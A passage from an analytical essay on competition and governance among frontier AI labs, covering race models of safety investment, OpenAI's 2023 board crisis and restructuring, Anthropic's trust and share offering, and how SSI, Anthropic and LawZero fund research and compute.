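For example, let a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 3. A company does better by being careful if p, the chance that its rival will be careful, is above 60%. If being the only careful company were less damaging, with b = 2, a 34% chance would be enough. But if a careless company gained more by exploiting a careful one, with c = 12, carelessness would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine of 4 for carelessness would reverse this, because a careful company would then get 10 rather than 8 against a careful rival, and 0 rather than −1 against a careless one.

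Askell and colleagues therefore name four things besides trust that help: a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is careless alone, and a larger shared loss when nobody is careful. Insulation from the market does help with the second. A lab with no customers loses little by waiting when a rival doesn't, so it can be careful before its rival is.

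Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has done better than a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

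OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. In the race model's terms, OpenAI was promising to set its e to zero. But OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, and a lab that distrusts its rivals could decide that none of them do.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that care only about profit may slow down even if they haven't promised to. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it can happen only when AI capabilities run ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is high, the firms keep to a slower pace. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending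 on what each firm expects the other to do. A founder's reputation could matter most in this middle range, because rivals have a reason to hold back if they believe the founder's lab will.

One lab acting alone can slow the race much less than a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's model, a common rule for all three labs would stretch the last stage before superhuman AI from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab slows down that much, its two rivals reduce the share of compute they devote to capabilities research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but unilateral restraint appears to help, though not nearly enough.

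On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan argues that such an accord can reduce risk but won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, labs required to devote more compute to safety also put more into capabilities research, which cancels part of the benefit.

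### What an insider can change

People who stay at the labs can reply that the rules of competition are not fixed and that insiders are well placed to change them. Anthropic's safety policy probably influenced its rivals and several laws. Insiders can also shape the models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains a move from a grantmaking organisation to a job helping to design Claude's character, which an outsider could only criticise.

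The race model supports the part of this reply about law. In the earlier example of two labs with d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, if a regulator required every lab to keep a safety level of at least 0.7, the follower could no longer threaten to drop to 0.2, so the leader could keep its safety at 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 10%, and the leader would be safer than the law requires. Unlike a founder's promise, a law would restrain the rival, but this depends on the regulator being able to measure safety and enforce the rule on every lab, both of which are hard.

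Amodei's November essay asks for rules of roughly this kind. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that they should add to existing liability law, so that a company that complies could still have to pay for harm it carelessly causes. That liability would also reduce the gain from being the only careless lab. Legislators can more easily believe that such rules are workable when a company that would have to follow them says so.

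Sceptics have two good answers. A lab does not need to join the race to influence law, since Bengio addressed the Security Council without running a frontier company. Labs also have a stake in how any rule works. Zarkesh expects every method of slowing AI to favour some labs over others, and a company will always be able to find reasonable objections to a method that hurts it. Even Anthropic may find it hard to tell which of its objections are about safety.

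### What would count against the sceptics

The sceptics claim that competition forces labs to race and, separately, that founders' intentions make no difference. If all the labs slowed down together after a frightening accident, that would refute the first claim but not the second, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would do the same purely to protect their profits.

Evidence that intentions matter would have to come from a lab under pressure. The best evidence would be a lab that accepts a delay long enough to lose much of its lead over a close rival, and sticks to it when the rival keeps going. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run could become an example, but the company announced it only at the end of November 2026. Its earlier behaviour mostly supports the sceptics. Besides the commitment to pause, Zarkesh says Anthropic gave way to competitive pressure over zero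 data retention, under which an AI company does not store its customers' data. Anthropic had decided to drop this option but then reversed the decision.

Evidence that restraint at one lab led to restraint at another would also count against the sceptics. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text that labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an "olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same, though OpenAI may also think that a limit based on this measure would suit it. If Anthropic and Google publish their own figures, and the labs then agree on a limit that requires the leader to give something up, the sceptics will have been too pessimistic about cooperation.

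Labs that fall behind may provide the clearest test, since both the race model and the experiment suggest that they are the first to compromise on safety. If a safety-first lab lost its lead but kept its safety reviews as long as before, while rivals in the same position shortened theirs, it would be hard to argue that its founders' intentions made no difference.

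## Who can overrule managers on safety

A lab that is losing its lead will keep its long safety reviews only if its managers want to or somebody with power over them insists. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all looked for a legal structure that would give another body that power. DeepMind asked Google for one and did not get it. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but it has never publicly opposed the company's managers.

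### What the law asks of directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors may turn down a profitable release if they think it would hurt the company in the long run, and courts seldom overrule them. But shareholders who disagree can elect other directors. The power to appoint the board therefore tends to matter more than the board's legal duties.

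A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors. The directors must serve the purpose in its charter. If they don't, members of the public generally can't sue, but the state attorney general can, because that office protects charitable assets.

Shareholders still elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, unless its charter says otherwise. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose, so people harmed by the company's AI can't use this rule. Those who sue must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A wealthy charity could easily afford that, but it would probably lose its case, because the law treats directors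 as having done their duty if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

The law protects directors who want to be careful about safety, but it rarely requires them to be. If Larch, the invented lab that stood to lose $900 million in sales by testing for three more months, were a public benefit corporation, its directors could delay the release, and a shareholder who sued over the lost money would very likely fail. A shareholder who sued over safety would probably also fail if the directors released the model on schedule.

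The labs' own arrangements go beyond these basic rules in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them | Who can sue over the mission | When safety and profit conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind under Google | Google | Google | Nobody outside, as far as is known | Google has the last word |
| OpenAI's nonprofit and capped-profit arm, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's existing directors | The nonprofit's directors | Attorneys general | The mission comes first |
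| OpenAI Group, since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | Attorneys general and large shareholders | On safety, directors may consider only the mission |
| Anthropic as a listed company | The trust chooses four, and the founders' share decides the other three | The trust for its four, shareholders for the rest | Large shareholders | Directors balance the two |

### DeepMind's bid for independence

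When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a contract from the time of the sale gave this board control of any human-level AI that DeepMind built. Such a contract would give the board no say over weaker systems, and Google would have had a strong reason to contest it by the time it applied. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the board first met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk came away thinking the exercise was worthless. He later helped found OpenAI.

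According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, DeepMind's leaders then negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure. The leaders thought no single company should control powerful AI, so one idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofits use. In spring 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended without a deal. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

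DeepMind's founders were asking for control after they had sold the company to Google. Google owned the shares and covered DeepMind's losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except the possibility that they and their researchers would leave. DeepMind's managers may still be able to hold back a model, but Google can replace them if it disagrees.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

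OpenAI's founders started with a nonprofit, so they had no owner to persuade. Its 2018 Charter said that its main duty was "to humanity". When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board stayed in charge and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

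Any protection for safety came from the board. The profit cap probably did little, because investors still want more profit until their returns get close to the limit. The cap mattered more for who would own the enormous gains that human-level AI might bring.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors did not need anyone's permission. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

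By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Many employees also had shares at stake. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had voted him out, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

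The directors lost, although no court overturned their decision, because OpenAI's value lay mainly in its staff and computing supply. Microsoft already provided the computing and was ready to hire the staff. The board could have closed the lab, and according to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But the same people would then have continued much the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them, so it is hard to see what holding out would have achieved for safety.

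It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, since a board that can't believe its chief executive can't oversee safety. The directors gave staff no detailed explanation at the time, and they might have kept more support with a clear one. The episode is therefore good evidence that staff and a supplier can defeat a board, but poor evidence of what they would do if a board publicly refused to release a dangerous model.

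### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

A year later OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would lose control and, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), would no longer oversee the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says the petition rested on serious misconceptions. But ten days before that letter, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

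Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "statement of no objection" to OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025, after reviewing it for more than a year. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also agreed not to oppose it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025). The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and dropped its profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

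OpenAI's foundation owns about a quarter of the company but appoints all its directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Under Delaware's conditions, it can do this even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

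The most unusual condition requires the company's own directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations. If Larch worked under OpenAI's rule, its directors could not consider the $900 million once they had agreed that the delay was a safety question. Its managers would then have a reason to describe the extra testing as a matter of product quality, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides what counts as safety.

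Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt to use that control, though its outcome supports his larger point. So does the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the foundation overruled the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they sit on. The attorneys general required the foundation to have at least two directors without a seat on the company's board within a year, which still allowed a large majority to serve on both. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

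The foundation also lost some leverage over Microsoft. Under the companies' earlier agreement, OpenAI's board could decide that OpenAI had reached human-level AI, which would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The October 2025 deal required an independent panel to verify such a claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified the claim or until 2030, whichever came first.

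The attorneys general may be the strongest part of the arrangement. If OpenAI broke its commitments, they could go to court, and employees couldn't stop them by threatening to resign. But they would first have to learn of the breach, and a state law office is not well placed to judge whether a model is safe. Their successors may also care less about AI. Private individuals would find it harder to hold OpenAI to its commitments. Musk, who had given OpenAI much of its early money, sued it in 2024. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) uses the case to argue that corporate law already regulates AI, since both sides fought over charitable purpose and directors' duties. But few people could afford a similar lawsuit or would have a donor's reason to bring one.

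### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general protects its mission in the same way. It relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust say it adds to the public benefit corporation structure by letting people who don't own the company choose directors. Trustees hold no stock in Anthropic, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as insulated from any financial interest in the company.

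The trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors through a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits. The seven co-founders share one Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide the other three seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over this vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

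Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees therefore can't veto a release themselves, but they can give advice, choose directors who would vote against it, or replace directors who would not. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust's directors time to object.

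This gives the trust a lot of power if it fills its seats, but for much of 2026 it did not. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, gave it four of the seven directors in April. One of the four resigned in May, and loops points out that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, he could have released a model over the objections of the trust's three directors if Daniela Amodei and the investors' director had agreed with him.

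Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. Nobody outside the trust has to approve the choice, though the trust must notify the board's nominating committee beforehand. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she can serve on it because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee.

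The trustees' expertise also matters, because to overrule a chief executive about a model, they or their directors would need to understand the evidence well enough to doubt what the company's own researchers told them. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may well be harder to intimidate than younger specialists whose careers depend on the labs. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

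### Who can change the trust

Critics long suspected that shareholders could remove the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says one threshold before November 2025 was 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's shares and non-voting preferred stock. A second route involved majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

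Most of this stayed private until just before the company sold shares to the public. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and said it could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published its agreements with the trust and the founders among the 33 exhibits to its filing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

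Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value, carry votes only on a few matters, and are lost if the employee leaves for a rival. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The large suppliers that own stock mostly hold nonvoting shares.

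The new structure makes it much harder for investors to abolish the trust to make more money, which was the old worry. But the trust is supposed to check management, and the founders run the company. In a serious dispute over a release, the trust's directors could vote to delay it or even dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could then ask the staff to help them change the trust. Anthropic's employees would formally have the deciding role that OpenAI's employees took for themselves in 2023. They might side with the trust, particularly if it explained its reasons better than OpenAI's board did, but they would be choosing between their chief executive and four trustees whom many of them had never met.

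Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will face election each year, according to KSL. An outside investor who bought most of the voting stock would need years to replace the directors it could vote on, and still could not choose the directors the trust appoints. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If he is right, the trust's greatest influence may come long after Anthropic expects to build the most dangerous systems.

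### What Anthropic tells its investors

The cover of Anthropic's filing states the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests and calls the governance structure "novel", so anyone who bought the stock was warned that profit would not always come first. This warning would help the directors if a shareholder sued over a costly delay, because the shareholder could hardly claim to have expected an ordinary company.

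Mowshowitz thinks the filing could have gone further. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it does not fully maximise profits, but plays down how much it would pay for safety and how large the danger is. He also thinks that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic treats slower development as something for the whole industry to agree on. A month later, and less than two weeks after the share offering, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run without waiting for anyone else, so the filing was a poor guide to what the company would do in this case. Shareholders had no vote on the delay and no obvious way to stop it, which is how the structure is supposed to work.

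But the decision came from Amodei, and the trust is not publicly known to have overruled him or any other manager. Its visible actions have been appointments and commentary. Anthropic's safety policy had required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, yet the trust made no widely known public objection when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with two pages of comment from the trust, after twelve pages of self-assessment by the company. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, and a chief executive may never propose something they expect the board to refuse. Outsiders wouldn't see either kind of influence, so the lack of a public conflict doesn't show whether the trust works.

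SSI has disclosed even less about its governance. Its full name, Safe Superintelligence Inc., indicates a corporation, but it has not said who elects its directors, how votes are divided or whether it is a public benefit corporation. In his July 2025 letter to staff and investors, Sutskever acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI and wrote that the company would rather finish its work. He presumably had the power to refuse a sale then, but outsiders can't tell whether his investors could force one later. This matters a great deal because SSI's whole safety plan is to resist commercial pressure.

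### Are self-appointed guardians a good idea?

Legal scholars disagree about whether any of this can work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how a company's pursuit of profit gradually crowds out its other aims. The note applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both raised billions of dollars after ChatGPT started a race to make money from AI. This drift can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because directors who believe in the mission can approve one reasonable compromise after another to get the money and staff the lab needs to continue.

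OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. It went from nonprofit to capped profit to uncapped profit, and said each time that the change would help it pursue its mission. Anthropic's history fits less well, because the trust gained seats as the company grew. But the founders also gained votes, and they are the people the trust would have to restrain.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object to having guardians at all. Both labs take money from investors who want profit, then let guardians whom those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter say in their abstract, which LexBlog reprinted, that companies have tried this only once before, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where it harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission.

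After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the company kept an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. The decision left the board with less control over the sales it had tried to end. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who wanted more oversight of Altman lost their seats and he returned in a stronger position.

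But one failed precedent is weak evidence, and Ben & Jerry's resembles DeepMind more than Anthropic because its independent board worked inside a subsidiary, and the parent company could sell part of the business over the board's objections. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board of the parent company itself. The complaint about investors is also weaker now that Anthropic has explained the arrangement in a public filing, since people who dislike it can buy other shares. But investors' informed consent doesn't protect the public, who would bear most of the harm if the trustees made a bad decision about safety.

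The trust's defenders can reply that letting shareholders choose every director would be worse, because the people deciding how much risk to take would answer only to those who profit from it. Trustees with no stock can at least refuse without losing money. Anthropic has often called the trust an experiment, and it could improve on an ordinary board even if it has flaws.

That reply answers Fried and Reiter, but it doesn't show that guardians can replace public rules. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court, discusses external regulation of AI before how companies should govern themselves, and warns about companies undermining that regulation. The trustees' power, like a founder's promise, restrains only their own lab. If that lab waits while a rival goes ahead, its staff and suppliers may blame the trustees.

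## Who pays for the research and the computers

Trustees can vote to delay a model, but they can't pay the lab's bills during the delay. Funders may influence what a lab studies even if they have no vote. Safety-first labs have drawn on private investors willing to wait, computing suppliers, customers, the stock market, gifts and government grants.

### Investors who are willing to wait

SSI has relied on private investment. It raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, from investors including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks put in a quarter of that, and Google and Nvidia also invested. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* says that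 even investors had seen little of the research.

If both valuations include the new money, SSI's early investors bought 20% of the company for $1 billion. The next round, seven months later, diluted their stake to 18.75%, but at the new price it was worth $6 billion on paper. SSI had sold no products or services between the rounds.

Investors can therefore get their money back without a product by selling their shares to somebody more optimistic. A larger company could also buy the whole lab, though Sutskever has said he would rather finish the work. Alternatively, SSI could license a discovery to labs that have customers. Anyone who buys the shares or the company must still believe that the research will eventually earn money.

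That belief doesn't have to be very strong. Press reports before Anthropic's share offering put the valuation it was seeking at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Suppose SSI would be worth $2 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring later dilution and the cost of waiting, someone who invested at the $32 billion valuation would break even on average if the chance of success were 1.6%, and would need a 16% chance to expect ten times their money. Such an investor gains little from a product that earns $100 million a year and distracts the researchers, so a straight shot suits them fairly well.

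SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities suits its investors less well. A firm that invests $500 million can lose no more than that, whether the research comes to nothing or SSI builds something that harms millions of people. Patient investors give the lab time, but they have no special financial reason to make sure it spends that time on safety.

### SSI's deal with Nvidia

Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. Both companies called the investment "substantial" but gave no figure. According to the business news site Verdict, Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, which would be more than SSI's two earlier rounds combined. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI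 lab*.

Much of the investment will presumably return to Nvidia as payment for hardware. Nvidia has made similar deals with other labs. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and it planned to pay as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2025). Under terms like these, a lab that slows its expansion also slows its funding. SSI's terms are private, and they may give it more freedom.

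Besides giving Nvidia shares, SSI will work with it on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, drawing on what Nvidia calls SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". This makes Nvidia a little like a first customer. Some of SSI's researchers will probably spend time on another company's products, which is one of the distractions SSI hoped to avoid.

Relying mainly on one supplier has other risks. A lab writes much of its software for a particular kind of chip, so switching takes time. The supplier can raise prices, or serve bigger customers first when chips are scarce. Anthropic protects itself with software that divides its work among four kinds of chip, but this took "years of significant investment", according to its filing, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A lab as small as SSI can hardly afford the same protection.

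Still, SSI has shown that it can change suppliers, and the change may have made it more independent in one respect, because Google owns a rival lab while Nvidia mainly wants to sell hardware. Nvidia gains when SSI trains larger models, whether or not anyone outside SSI ever uses them, so it has less reason than an ordinary investor to press for an early release and more reason to encourage a bigger training run.

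### Cloud companies that are also investors

OpenAI recognised early that its funding could change its research. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean "changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling that technology and its exclusive cloud provider.

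Within a year, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, which let developers pay to use its language models. Microsoft's money had therefore delayed the change of focus only briefly. It is hard to say whether Microsoft caused the change. OpenAI's growing need for compute could explain it, but a software company that has paid for a technology usually wants something to sell.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in October 2025. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI freer to choose other suppliers. OpenAI could pay its much larger bill only by selling a great deal of AI.

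Anthropic depends on a wider range of companies. Starting in 2023, Amazon invested about $8 billion, a stake worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

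These commitments have since grown. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, citing an amended filing, that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver, so Anthropic doesn't owe money for data centres they never finish.

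The three companies mostly hold nonvoting shares, but they have other ways to influence Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its filing that they could serve their own AI businesses first when compute is short, and could learn about its plans from its orders. They also buy its models, and nearly half of its revenue comes through their online marketplaces. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute, buys its models, sells them to others and competes with it.

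There is no well-known case of a cloud company telling Anthropic what to research. The influence is probably less direct. Anthropic has to make its models run well on its partners' chips and keep demand for them high enough to use the computing capacity it has bought.

Anthropic now plans to depend less on its competitors by leasing data centres through other partners. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. This weakens the cloud companies' influence over Anthropic, but the company would still owe rent if it delayed a model.

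### Customers, shareholders and buying too much compute

Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly enough to make such commitments seem reasonable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that annual revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

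Customers now pay for research on a scale that no investor has offered SSI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in those six months Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running models for customers. Serving customers took about a fifth of the total. This weakens Sutskever's argument that product labs have much less compute for research than their spending suggests.

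But the money brings pressure. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. In the filing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to first-half revenue, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Not every breach is dangerous, but a company that looks harder for breaches will lose more of its paying customers.

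Compute is Amodei's biggest worry because a lab must order it a year or two before it knows what customers will want. He said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and took in $800 billion in revenue, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he has said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

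He gave Patel a simplified example of how demand affects research. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. It uses the other half for training and makes a profit of $50 billion. The table adds a bad year and a good one, keeping his ratio of $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute used to serve customers.

| Revenue | Compute customers use | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
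|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Amodei concluded that a lab chooses how much compute to buy, but demand then largely determines how much is left for research. Commercial success can therefore leave less compute for research, including safety research. Managers could turn the extra customers away and keep all $50 billion for research, but in this example they would give up $60 billion of profit. He also explained that labs don't spend everything on training because without revenue they couldn't raise money or sign deals for the next year's compute. SSI has so far raised money and signed compute deals without revenue, though on a much smaller scale.

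By November 2026 Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was running at $67.2 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be $3.5 billion short in the first year, before paying for staff or anything else. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the total falls due before the end of 2030, which works out at about $117 billion a year after the first year. The shortfall would then be about $50 billion a year, and the $131 billion of cash Anthropic had in October would run out after about three and a half years.

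On these figures, Anthropic could easily afford a delay of a few weeks, but several years without growth would ruin it. The cost also depends on what it delays. If it postpones a training run, it can use the chips to serve customers, provided there is enough demand. If it postpones a release, it may lose sales and still owe for the chips. Pausing training is therefore cheaper than withholding a finished model, which helps safety if the greatest dangers come from training more capable systems. But this works only for a while, because customers eventually lose interest in a lab whose models fall behind.

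Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can push down the share price by selling, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Even before the offering, prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% after the third-quarter results, according to Mowshowitz, despite the quarter's rapid growth.

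### How far LawZero's budget would go

LawZero started much smaller, with 15 staff at its launch in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its first $30 million would last about 18 months. A grant from the Gates Foundation later brought the total above $35 million. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million, at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar).

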